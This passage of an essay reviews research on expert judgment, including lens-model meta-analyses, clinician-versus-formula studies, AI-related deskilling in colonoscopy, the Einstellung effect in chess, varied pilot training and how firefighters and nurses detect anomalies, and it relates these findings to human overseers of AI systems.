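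For experts, $C$ was 0.17, which adds a modest 0.06 or so to an accuracy of roughly 0.48. Experts' additional knowledge roughly makes up for their noise, so they are almost as accurate as the models of themselves, whereas novices are about 0.1 less accurate than theirs.

Correlations of this kind may also understate what an overseer contributes. They average over all cases, so a fact that is decisive in one case in a thousand hardly changes them. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue, and a person could be excellent at spotting such cues and still have a $C$ near zero.

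Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, but the comparison is unfair to them because they mostly faced different and less predictable tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth tried to correct for this by holding $R_e$ and $C$ constant, and found experts more consistent but still no more accurate. However, experts compare best with novices on $C$, so holding it constant removes some of the benefit of expertise that the comparison is meant to measure.

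Kaufmann and colleagues reached a similar result from 49 judgment tasks in 31 studies. Average accuracy was 0.39, with a $G$ of 0.63, an $R_s$ of 0.77 and an $R_e$ of 0.73. Correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies raised these figures to 0.45, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.81. Experts had a corrected accuracy of 0.47 and students 0.46. Kaufmann and colleagues left out $C$ because earlier work had put its average at only 0.08. They also warn that just one of their studies gave experts and students the same tasks, so neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about what a given expert gains from experience.

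Accuracy varied by field, from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business before the corrections. An earlier review of 43 tasks, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, also found that accuracy was lowest in psychology, at 0.22. These figures are compatible with Shanteau's listing of clinical psychologists as poor performers, although accuracy in business was higher than his classification of stockbrokers would suggest. The business tasks included forecasts of advertising sales and bankruptcies as well as share prices.

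How much a model improves on its judge is less settled. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models generally beat judges and saw no clear sign that the advantage depended on expertise, whereas Karelaia and Hogarth found it larger for less experienced judges. The advantage also depends on the corrections. Kaufmann and colleagues put it at 0.07 without them, and it rises to 0.17 when both the models' and the judges' accuracy are corrected. They report 0.23 with corrections, but that figure subtracts the judges' uncorrected accuracy of 0.39 from the models' corrected accuracy of 0.62.

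### Evidence on the two conditions

Across the studies in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, $R_e$ was uncorrelated with $G$, which means that judges weighted the cues about as well when outcomes were hard to predict as when they were easy. This conflicts less than it seems to with Kahneman and Klein's claim that skilled intuition develops only where validity is high, because good weights don't guarantee good judgments. When $C$ is zero, $r_a$ can't exceed $R_e$ however well someone has learned. Most of the tasks were also laboratory exercises in which the experimenter had picked out the cues. In the field studies, which are closer to professional work, judges were more consistent where the environment was more predictable.

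In the studies that tracked learning, people's accuracy rose with practice, by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found that telling people how the cues relate to the outcome (task information) helped them, but found no evidence that telling them the outcome of each case (outcome feedback) did. Earlier experiments had found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with perhaps two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where it may even impede learning.

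This makes sense if outcomes are uncertain. A physician may judge a patient's condition correctly and see the patient die anyway, and if she changes her judgment in response, she is reacting to chance. Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal, and feedback on outcomes can be rapid without being unequivocal. A hundred laboratory trials are very few compared with a career, so the experiments don't show that professionals learn nothing from outcomes. But they do suggest that an overseer who only hears whether each decision turned out well may need far more cases to learn from than one whose instructors explain which cues mattered.

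How people receive the cues also seems to matter. In some studies, researchers gave judges the cues as explicit values, while in others judges had to find and assess the cues themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.46 when researchers supplied the values and 0.62 when judges worked them out. Over all tasks, $C$ was also higher when judges found their own cues (0.13 compared with 0.03), presumably because they used information that the researchers hadn't thought to include. The comparisons are between different studies, so other differences could explain the results. Still, they give a reason for caution about an overseer who sees only a row of scores from the AI system.

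### Why formulas beat clinicians

Kahneman and Klein cite a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues that updated Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas. It covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate than people in 63 studies, there was no difference in 65, and people were more accurate in only 8. Formulas were much more accurate on tasks as different as predicting college grades, suicide attempts and job turnover, and detecting throat infections.

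Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at judgment. The tasks generally involved noisy or highly complex situations, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. When cues are weak, statistical analysis can detect a relation that no one would notice from experience. A formula then applies that relation the same way every time, while a clinician who discovers it will still weigh it differently from day to day.

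If the problem were general incompetence, some studies should show clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that a formula used. Kahneman and Klein say that this research tradition hasn't produced any convincing case. They think such a case is unlikely, because people with enough experience and rapid feedback will normally find simple, valid cues.

Low validity is a reasonable explanation for the formulas' advantage, and it fits the 65 ties, in which clinicians did about as well as a formula. The explanation would be stronger if someone had sorted the 136 studies by how predictable their outcomes were and shown that the formulas' advantage shrank as predictability rose. Without that analysis, low validity remains a general description of the tasks. Bootstrapping results don't support the explanation either, since Karelaia and Hogarth found that the model's advantage over the judge was larger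 in more predictable environments. This is partly arithmetic, because noise lowers a judge's accuracy more when there is more accuracy to lose, but it means that low validity can't be the only reason formulas win.

Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms also outperform people when validity is very high. On automatic airport trains, for instance, nearly every decision is easy, and a human driver would fail mainly through occasional lapses of attention. By this account, people compete best with formulas between these extremes, in tasks where the cues are good enough to learn but not so reliable that attention is all that matters.

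These comparisons provide little evidence about situations that are unfamiliar to the formula, because researchers can only measure its accuracy once they have a body of similar cases. The results are a good reason to use formulas for routine predictions in a stable clinic, but they don't show whether a formula or a clinician would do better in the month after the mix of patients changes.

### When AI takes over the practice

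An AI system can reduce an overseer's opportunity to learn even where the environment is highly valid. Once the system handles routine cases, she makes fewer judgments herself. If she sees its answer before forming her own, she also doesn't find out whether she would have been right. The environment is as regular as before, so a formula fitted to it would have the same $R_e$, but her $G$ or $R_s$ may decline.

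Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and afterwards they performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

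A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was observational, with no comparison group of centres that continued without AI, so it can't show that the software caused the drop. Critics also pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. Even with the software running, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill might explain this if the software made up for only part of it. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients might also explain it, since either would have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

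Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to build. The doctors may have kept their skill but, being used to the software marking each growth, searched the screen less carefully when it was off. This difference matters for oversight because a warning and a few unassisted sessions could restore a habit of attention much faster than lost knowledge.

Unlike experienced doctors, trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. A trainee who has the software from her first day may never get the practice that Kahneman and Klein's account requires, and comparing experienced doctors before and after they start using it can't detect this. A better test would be to randomly assign trainees and experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, and then have them all examine similar patients without it.

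## Experts outside the range of their experience

Even a doctor whose skills haven't declined will meet patients unlike those she learned from. Some psychologists describe this problem much as engineers describe distribution shift, by comparing people's experience with the cases where they later apply it.

### Learning settings and target settings

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, separate the setting in which people learn something, $L$, from the target setting in which they apply it, $T$. A learning environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates. She learns from past candidates how test scores relate to performance, then uses the scores to predict how new candidates will do. The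 settings can match or diverge in six ways:

| Case | Relation | The manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | $L = T$ | Scores predict performance perfectly. |
| B (kind) | $L \approx T$ | Scores predict performance imperfectly, because of chance. |
| C (wicked) | $L$ is part of $T$ | The firm never hired low scorers, so she has not seen how they perform. |
| D (wicked) | $T$ is part of $L$ | High scorers have stopped applying, and she doesn't know it. |
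| E (wicked) | $L$ and $T$ overlap | The people she hired had excellent mentors, who raised their performance. |
| F (wicked) | Nothing in common | She judges candidates by their looks, which have nothing to do with performance. |

If $x$ is a candidate's score and $y$ is the candidate's performance, the table describes several distribution shifts. C and D are covariate shifts, because the mix of scores changes while a given score can still predict the same performance. C is more serious because the firm starts considering low scorers, so the manager has to guess about people she has never observed, much as Maven's detector had to deal with snow. In D, she has observed every kind of candidate who still applies, so her prediction for each of them should be as accurate as before, but she mistakenly expects a star among them.

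Case E can be a concept shift. If the next recruits get no mentor, the same score predicts lower performance than her experience suggests. Hogarth and colleagues also use E for combinations of C and D, so it doesn't correspond to a single kind of shift. The hiring example for F involves no shift, since looks didn't predict performance in the past either. A better example would be a manager who moves to a firm where nothing she has learned applies.

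A kind environment doesn't guarantee accurate judgment. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that with enough noise, predictions in case B can be worse than in some wicked environments. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a kind environment is necessary for accurate judgment. The distinction between kind and wicked environments is more useful for deciding how to improve judgment. More experience reduces errors due to chance, but it may not reduce those due to a systematic mismatch. A changing environment isn't always wicked. People can learn the cycle of the seasons, for example, because their experience includes the pattern of change.

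People tend to assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that this assumption is often good enough, since many decisions require only a rough answer. It is also simple, whereas working out how the settings differ is difficult even for someone who suspects a mismatch. A manager who knows that her records leave out low scorers still doesn't know how those people would have performed.

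### The physician who was always right

Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment concerns a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions, and the patients he picked out did fall ill. The medical writer Lewis Thomas, who told the story, called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary," because he was infecting patients by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

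The physician's feedback was plentiful and seemed unequivocal, and every patient who fell ill gave him more reason to trust his method. In the lens model, his $G$ would have looked high for as long as he kept touching patients. He never saw a patient he had singled out but not touched, and only such patients could show whether he could recognise typhoid. Hogarth and colleagues classify self-fulfilling predictions of this kind as case E.

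Decisions can also cut off experience in less dramatic ways. A manager who drops a new process after early bad results never finds out whether it would have improved. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Similarly, an overseer who shuts off an AI system whenever she distrusts it may never learn which of its answers were right, so her distrust can persist after engineers have fixed the fault.

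### Skill in some tasks but not in others

Fractionated expertise makes sense if the conditions for learning differ between tasks in the same profession. Kahneman and Klein give the example of weather forecasters, who are better at routine forecasts of temperature and precipitation than at forecasting hail. A forecaster predicts the temperature every day and learns the next day whether she was right. Hail is much rarer, so she has fewer chances to learn what precedes it.

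Hail may also be harder to predict, even for someone who has studied many hailstorms. The forecasters' lower success doesn't show whether they lack practice or valid cues. They can get more practice by studying records of old storms, but if valid cues are lacking, they need better instruments, and nobody should put much trust in a hail forecast until they have them.

Klein is more interested in experts who perform the same task throughout their careers but encounter unfamiliar situations, such as a fire commander at an unusual fire. This is harder for an organisation to manage. A weather service can find out that its forecasters are bad at predicting hail and send those forecasts to a specialist, but a fire department can't list in advance the unusual fires its commanders will face. Physicians face both problems, since they are better at some diagnoses than others and occasionally see a condition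 that is new to them.

### Known emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, so researchers can change how an emergency appears while leaving the correct response the same. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams did this in a 2013 study. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that 18 active Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly in a high-fidelity simulator to emergencies that matched the ones they had practised. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in situations that differed from typical training, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

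The pilots had just shown that they knew what to do, so ignorance of the procedures can't explain their errors. Geven thinks they lacked practice in recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. Standard drills don't provide this practice, because the pilots know what is coming and when. By this account, a covariate shift was enough to make experienced professionals fail at a task they could otherwise perform.

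Surprise is another possible explanation. Flight Safety Foundation reported that Michael Gillen, who studied startled pilots, told a meeting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. During that time, pilots tend to respond in familiar patterns. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested surprise more directly by comparing how airline pilots recovered from an aerodynamic stall when they expected it and when they didn't. They later cited the result as evidence that predictable training produces brittle skills, which transfer well to predictable tests but may fail in a real emergency.

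Both explanations may be correct, since an emergency in an unfamiliar form is also likely to be a surprise. An overseer who is merely startled may recover in half a minute, if the emergency allows that much time, but waiting won't help one who has never learned to recognise the problem.

### Experts under new rules

A pilot who recognises an emergency in an unfamiliar form can still use the response she learned, but when the rules change, that response may be wrong. In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players compete against a computer in modified versions of the game. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, report that experts had more trouble than novices with changes to the game's deep structure, while novices had more trouble with changes to its appearance. The experts may have struggled because their procedures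 had become automatic and were therefore hard to set aside and replace.

Modifying the game hurt the experts' play more than the novices', but the experts had started out better and still beat the novices. Someone choosing a bridge partner for the new game should therefore still pick an expert, though they shouldn't expect the expert to play as well as before.

Experts can lose their advantage over novices when the rules change. In *Expertise as mental set*, the psychologist Jennifer Wiley cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which accountants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new rule correctly, even though they had just read about it. This was a concept shift, because the same expense now called for a different answer. Similarly, an overseer who hears that an ally has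 started using the enemy's model of tank might still mistake the ally's tanks for the enemy's.

Bilalić and colleagues object that studies of this kind don't test experts on what they are expert in. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which nobody is an expert yet. They make the same objection to a 1995 experiment in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. They say that serving drinks without spilling them doesn't make someone an expert at judging that angle. The finding may also be wrong, since a more controlled replication in 1997 found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

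The objection works against the claim that expertise makes people inflexible in general, but it is less reassuring about oversight. An accountant remains responsible for tax returns when the law changes, even if the change makes her a novice and nobody points it out. Her employer needs to know how much of her skill carries over, whether or not we call the changed task a new one.

### When a known answer hides a better one

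Familiar knowledge can get in the way even if the rules stay the same. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five problems about measuring water with jugs, all of which they could solve by one method. That method also worked on the next two problems, but so did a shorter one, which over 80% of people missed. He then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed. In a control group that skipped the first five problems, 5% failed.

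People who have solved five puzzles are hardly experts, so Bilalić and colleagues adapted the experiment for strong chess players. They showed 34 players a position and asked them to find the shortest way to win. All the players quickly saw a five-move win by smothered mate, a famous sequence that young players learn. A less familiar sequence won in three. The players had unlimited time, and they all said they were looking for a shorter win.

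Those who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the three-move win available. The researchers also showed 24 weaker players only this second position, to see how hard the three-move win was to find.

| Players | Found the shorter win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
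|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| International masters | 3 of 6 | All who had missed it |
| Masters | 2 of 11 | All who had missed it |
| Candidate masters | 0 of 11 | All who had missed it |
| Class A | Not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | Not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Class C (average) | Not tested | 0 of 8 |

All 28 international masters, masters and candidate masters could find the shorter win, but 23 of them missed it when a familiar win was also available. International masters did about as well with the familiar win present as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. Each gap is three standard deviations of skill, or about 600 Elo points, which normally leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Bilalić and colleagues found similar differences with other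 positions and other strong players.

The players who failed did try to find a shorter win. They searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up, about as long as the successful players took to find it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eye movements of candidate masters. The players reported that they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking mostly at squares that mattered for the one they had already found. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) explains this as a side effect of recognition. Once a situation seems familiar, the knowledge it activates directs attention to information that fits and away from information that doesn't.

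Trying to keep an open mind is therefore not a reliable defence. Strong players also underestimate the problem. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 strong players, who predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of masters and no candidate masters found it.

The familiar solution did win the game, so the failure would not have changed the result of a real match. Experts seem better at escaping a familiar idea when it is bad. In a later eye-tracking experiment by other researchers, all the experts and most of the novices avoided a familiar move when it was a blunder. The effect is most troublesome when a familiar answer holds up when checked but a better one exists. The officer at the highway overpass was in roughly this position when he settled on a ladder belt and didn't think of a rope.

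The grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first, like everyone else, and spent no more time than the others looking for an alternative. Bilalić and colleagues think they got a perfect score because the rarer pattern was better established in their memories, so it came to mind within a few seconds. If so, the unusual solution was within the range of their experience, and we can infer little from their score about whether expertise eventually makes people more flexible or how grandmasters would cope outside that range.

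### House fires that changed

The recognition-primed decision model was originally based on fire commanders, but house fires have changed since older commanders gained their experience. Synthetic materials have replaced much of the wood and natural fibre in furniture, and many builders now use lightweight structural parts. In 2012 Stephen Kerber of Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, argued that these changes make house fires develop faster, leaving crews and residents less time.

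Some familiar cues have also changed meaning. A fast fire in a closed house can use up the available oxygen and die down, so a lack of visible flame may mean the fire is short of air rather than small. If a crew opens the door, the incoming air can make the fire grow rapidly. Lightweight floors may fail sooner and with less warning than solid timber, so a floor that feels firm is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. These changed cues are a concept shift, whereas an increase in speed alone might be a covariate shift, with more of the fast fires that commanders already knew.

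An officer with 23 years' experience, the average in Klein's 1980s study, had learned from fires going back to about the early 1960s. Much of that knowledge would still be useful, since heat still rises in a modern house. But years of service don't show how much of an officer's experience comes from modern fires, or whether he has noticed how they differ from older ones.

Commanders have an advantage over the accountants because they keep going to fires. If feedback is good, new experience should gradually correct the old. But feedback can mislead them as it did the typhoid physician. A commander who opens a door and sees the fire flare up may conclude that it was about to do so anyway, since he doesn't see what would have happened with the door closed. Researchers can see the effect of the air by burning similar rooms with the door open and closed. The changes in fires don't by themselves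 show that commanders' decisions got worse. To find out whether they did, someone would have to compare how officers trained on old fires and officers trained on new ones judge the same incidents.

### Adaptive expertise

In 1986 the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. A routine expert carries out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedures work, and so can modify them or invent new ones when conditions change. A routine expert in firefighting might know that a crew should get water onto a fire before opening more of the building, while an adaptive expert would also know that openings let in air the fire needs, and could work out what that means for a building with an unusual layout.

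The distinction may explain the evidence of brittle expertise. The 747 pilots had mostly practised emergencies in a standard form, and the bridge players had spent years under one set of rules, so neither group had much reason to develop more than routine skill. Perhaps people fail outside their experience because their training was too uniform, not because expertise can't extend further.

Calling people adaptive only after they have coped with something new explains very little. To be useful for choosing or training overseers, the idea of adaptiveness has to predict which kinds of practice will help. Varied practice is a plausible candidate. If the irrelevant details change from one exercise to the next, a trainee can't rely on them and has to learn the features and principles that stay the same.

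### A test of varied training

A 2018 experiment in Delft compared varied and predictable training for 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them did not know from their daily work, and practised handling engine and rudder failures. When one engine loses power, the other pushes the aircraft into a turn and a roll. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces, but they have less effect at low speed. Below about 80 knots they can no longer overcome the full thrust of a single engine, so adding power can worsen the turn and roll.

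Both groups flew 14 practice runs, which took about half an hour in total. The ten pilots in the predictable group knew which failure was coming and repeated the same exercises in blocks. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied details such as the timing, the side of the aircraft and the wind. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. They generally took longer to identify the failures, as one would expect if they had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

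The main test took place at a different simulated airport. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each kind of failure separately, but nobody had taught them how to land with both. They could keep their speed up, or use little power and descend more steeply. They could also reduce the difference in thrust between the engines.

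Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in flight. Three pilots in this group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse. As they slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, pilots with varied training had the good engine at 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% for the others. This suggests that the pilots with varied training understood the relation between speed and thrust, and weren't merely calmer.

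The difference in landings is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with 20 pilots. The researchers didn't assign pilots to the groups entirely at random. To balance the groups, they moved two instructors and a pilot with extra experience into the predictable group, which should have helped that group if anything. Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice and may have learned from it, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

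### How far the benefit extended

The experiment also included an emergency unrelated to uneven thrust. After take-off, the speed indicator began to drift below the true speed by one knot every second. Pilots could discover this by comparing the reading with other instruments or with how the aircraft handled. The varied group identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups also did not differ reliably in how surprised they felt or how well they said they understood the problem.

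The researchers had expected this, and used the test to check that one group wasn't simply better at handling surprises. Varied practice helped pilots deal with a new combination of failures that followed a principle they had practised, but it didn't measurably help with a different principle. Because only nine pilots in each group supplied a usable time, the test could have missed a modest general benefit.

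In Hogarth's terms, the training enlarged $L$ so that it covered more of $T$. This helps because many unfamiliar situations are new combinations of familiar causes. A commander who understands how air feeds a fire is better prepared for a house she has never seen. But pilots given varied training in engine failures still had to rely on other knowledge when an instrument gave false readings. A case that matches no learned pattern or principle calls for slower reasoning, which half an hour of varied practice wasn't designed to teach.

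Training aimed at the startle response might carry over more widely, because startle can accompany any emergency. According to Flight Safety Foundation, Gillen found that crews with such training performed equally well in two different scenarios, and he concluded that it was broadly effective. The training aimed to help crews through the period of impaired thinking, and he thought it should concentrate on the first 30 seconds. However, the study used only two scenarios, and crews who get through the startle may still not know what to do next.

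It is also unclear how long any of these benefits last. Gillen called for research over longer intervals, and the Delft pilots took their test soon after practice, so the result doesn't show how they would perform a year later. Lasting benefits matter more for rare failures than for common ones, because an overseer may wait years between her training and the first case that requires it.

Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments, for instance by letting people experience many simulated outcomes. In their earlier experiments, people who did this gave quite accurate and confident answers to probability problems that usually mislead people. But a simulation is kind only if it matches the conditions in which people will use what they learn. The Delft researchers could choose useful variations because engineers understand how thrust, speed and rudder interact. Instructors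 who train overseers of an AI system would need comparable knowledge of how it fails. If they build exercises only from recorded failures, overseers may become confident about those failures and remain unprepared for others.

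## How people notice that something is wrong

A person whose training doesn't fit an emergency has to set her habits aside and think slowly, but she has no reason to do that until she notices that the emergency is unusual.

### From expectation to doubt

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what the observer expects, given their understanding of the situation. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first become concerned that events are going wrong. They distinguish this from diagnosis, since a nurse can see that a baby is in trouble before she knows what the trouble is. Laboratory studies of problem solving often leave out detection because the experimenter gives participants the problem.

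*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes how doubt begins in the data/frame model. A frame is a story, map or other structure that accounts for what someone has observed. Observations suggest a frame, which then affects what the person looks for and how she interprets it. As long as nothing seems wrong, she adds detail to the frame. When an observation violates her expectations, she can question the frame or preserve it by explaining the observation away. If she questions it, she may compare it with alternatives, search for a new frame or replace the old one.

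Explaining an observation away can be right. Klein and colleagues describe a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking. She looked to her nurse like a baby with low blood sugar, but a test strip gave a reading between 45 and 90, and the unit treated only readings below 45 as critical. The nurse repeated the test several times and wondered whether the strips were faulty or she was using them wrongly. A laboratory test eventually gave a reading of 25. A stubborn person might also have kept the frame and rejected the measurement, but the nurse knew how babies with low blood sugar look and how test strips can fail.

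Explaining away anomalies sometimes turns into fixation on one interpretation. In studies of nuclear plants and steel mills, operators held on to an interpretation that had been correct or plausible at first and discounted later evidence against it. Staff who arrived later often identified the problem, presumably because they had no earlier interpretation to defend. Klein and colleagues suspect that people who have explained away several small anomalies become harder to persuade even with conclusive evidence, but they offer this as a prediction for others to test.

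Klein and colleagues challenge a 1986 model by the management scholar D. A. Cowan, in which discrepancies accumulate until they pass a threshold and people notice them. They object that the hard part is often recognizing a discrepancy in the first place. They write that none of their cases fits Cowan's model, but this is weak evidence, because they mostly chose cases with subtle cues and didn't code or count them.

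One of their examples even looks like a case of accumulating evidence. A nurse thought a very premature baby's fine tremors were seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The tremors grew stronger and more frequent, and by the third night she convinced a physician to order tests, which found a severe bleed. The nurse noticed the problem early, but the physician seems to have needed more evidence before ordering the tests.

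Experiments give some idea of what experience contributes. Sieck and colleagues presented a scenario from Kosovo to about 60 people, including laypeople and US Army information operations personnel. In the scenario, US forces had withdrawn the armoured escorts from a bus service for Serb students, and ridership had fallen from 60–80 a day to 10. 73% of participants identified the drop as the main problem, and experience made no difference to this. But 23% of those with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 10% of laypeople and 4% of trained personnel who had never served in the field. Only three participants thought of the true explanation, that the students' mothers wouldn't let them ride.

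The scenario included the numbers, so the drop was easy to notice, and the experiment mainly tested what people did about it. Asking why an unexpected result occurred can greatly affect what people discover. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, participants tried to discover how genes control other genes and got results that contradicted their starting hypothesis. Those who kept looking for evidence to support the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the unexpected results tended to find it.

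### The floor that collapsed

Klein's best-known example of noticing an anomaly is in his 1998 book *Sources of Power*. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire at the back. They sprayed it with water twice, and each time it flared back at them. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. TD Magazine (2010) repeats the more dramatic version from Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink*, in which the lieutenant shouts at his men to get out and the floor gives way seconds later.

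The main fire was in the basement, directly beneath the crew. When Klein questioned the lieutenant, it emerged that three of his expectations had failed:

| What he expected of a small kitchen fire | What he observed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Water should weaken it. | It came back as strongly as before. | The water wasn't reaching the main fire. |
| The living room should be fairly cool. | The room was very hot. | Heat was rising from below. |
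| A fire hot enough to heat the room should be noisy. | It was quiet. | The floor muffled the sound. |

The lieutenant didn't know that the house had a basement, that the basement was on fire, or that the floor was about to fail. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein (2011) writes in *Insight* that intuitions can feel like ESP because people can't trace where they came from.

To notice the anomaly, the lieutenant had to know how kitchen fires normally behave, but he didn't need to know anything about this basement. Noticing that something is wrong requires good knowledge of what is normal. Knowledge of the new case is needed only to work out what is happening. An expert can therefore sometimes detect that a case is unlike any she has met, even when she has no good answer to it.

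The lieutenant was also close enough to feel the heat and hear how quiet the fire was. A commander in the street would have had neither cue. NIOSH, the US agency that investigates firefighters' deaths, examined one fatal fire in which the incident commander did not know that a floor had collapsed inside the building. Surgeons who operate through small incisions with a camera told Klein and colleagues that they missed the feel of open surgery. An overseer who works from a video feed has the same disadvantage.

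Klein's story about the lieutenant doesn't show how often commanders notice such dangers. Klein learned of it because the lieutenant was right and survived. A commander who withdraws a crew from a sound building is unlikely to tell the story, and one who stays too long may not live to be interviewed. NIOSH's *A Career Captain and a Part-time Fire Fighter Die* (2009) describes a fire in Ohio where the homeowner told the first crew to arrive that the fire was in the basement. Unlike Klein's lieutenant, the crew knew where the fire was, but a section of floor still collapsed and killed two firefighters.

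### Recognising trouble and missing the normal

The neonatal nurses who suspected infections before blood tests detected them are often cited alongside the lieutenant, but they may have noticed trouble in a different way. In one incident, an experienced nurse walking past an incubator noticed a baby's poor colour and mottled skin. She then found that his temperature was unstable, his belly was slightly rounded and a small puncture in his heel was still bleeding several minutes after a blood sample was taken. She immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics. The trainee looking after the baby had noticed that he was sleepy and that his temperature had fallen over four readings, and had turned up the incubator's heat.

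Klein and colleagues think the trainee could see the colour of the baby's skin but had no alternative idea of what was happening that would make the colour meaningful. The experienced nurse already knew what an infected baby looks like. On this explanation, she recognised a familiar kind of trouble rather than noticing that something didn't fit. Her skill would help with infections like those she had seen, but might not with a disease that was new to her.

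The nurse research also doesn't show how accurate the nurses were. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published the cues they had drawn from the nurses' accounts, and Kahneman and Klein report that a training programme based on this work spread widely. But interviews about remembered cases can't establish how many infections the nurses missed or how many healthy babies they worried about.

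Knowing what is normal can also require very local knowledge. Researchers who watched nuclear plant operators found that minor equipment failures kept accumulating, and that staff could repair many of them only when the plant shut down. The operators had to remember the existing faults to interpret a new reading. An engineer who knew only how the plant was designed to work would have found anomalies everywhere. An overseer new to a region has a similar problem, because she doesn't yet know which of the odd things she sees are ordinary there.

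People are also more likely to notice trouble if they are looking for it. In about half of the nursing incidents that Klein and colleagues reviewed, the nurse was already alert, which helped her see what the early cues meant. Skilled weather forecasters similarly start by looking for the day's unsettled area, while less skilled ones more often just try to make the best estimate.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

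Unlike the nurse interviews, studies of family doctors count false alarms. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 consecutive children and young people who saw a doctor in Flanders. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. The researchers then checked which children went to hospital with a serious infection.

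Sensitivity is the share of serious infections that a gut feeling picked out, and specificity is the share of other children in whom the doctor had no such feeling. The Hospitalist gives these as 61.9% and 97.2%. A likelihood ratio combines them to show how much a result should change the odds of illness:

$$LR_+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} = \frac{0.619}{0.028} \approx 22, \qquad LR_- = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} = \frac{0.381}{0.972} \approx 0.39$$

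A gut feeling multiplied the odds of serious infection by about 22, and its absence multiplied them by about 0.4. The study's best-known figure, a likelihood ratio of 25.5, applies to children whose clinical assessment suggested nothing serious, the group in which a gut feeling could add most. According to Pulse Today, six of these children (0.2%) turned out to have a serious infection. Acting on gut feelings would have caught two of the six and raised 44 false alarms.

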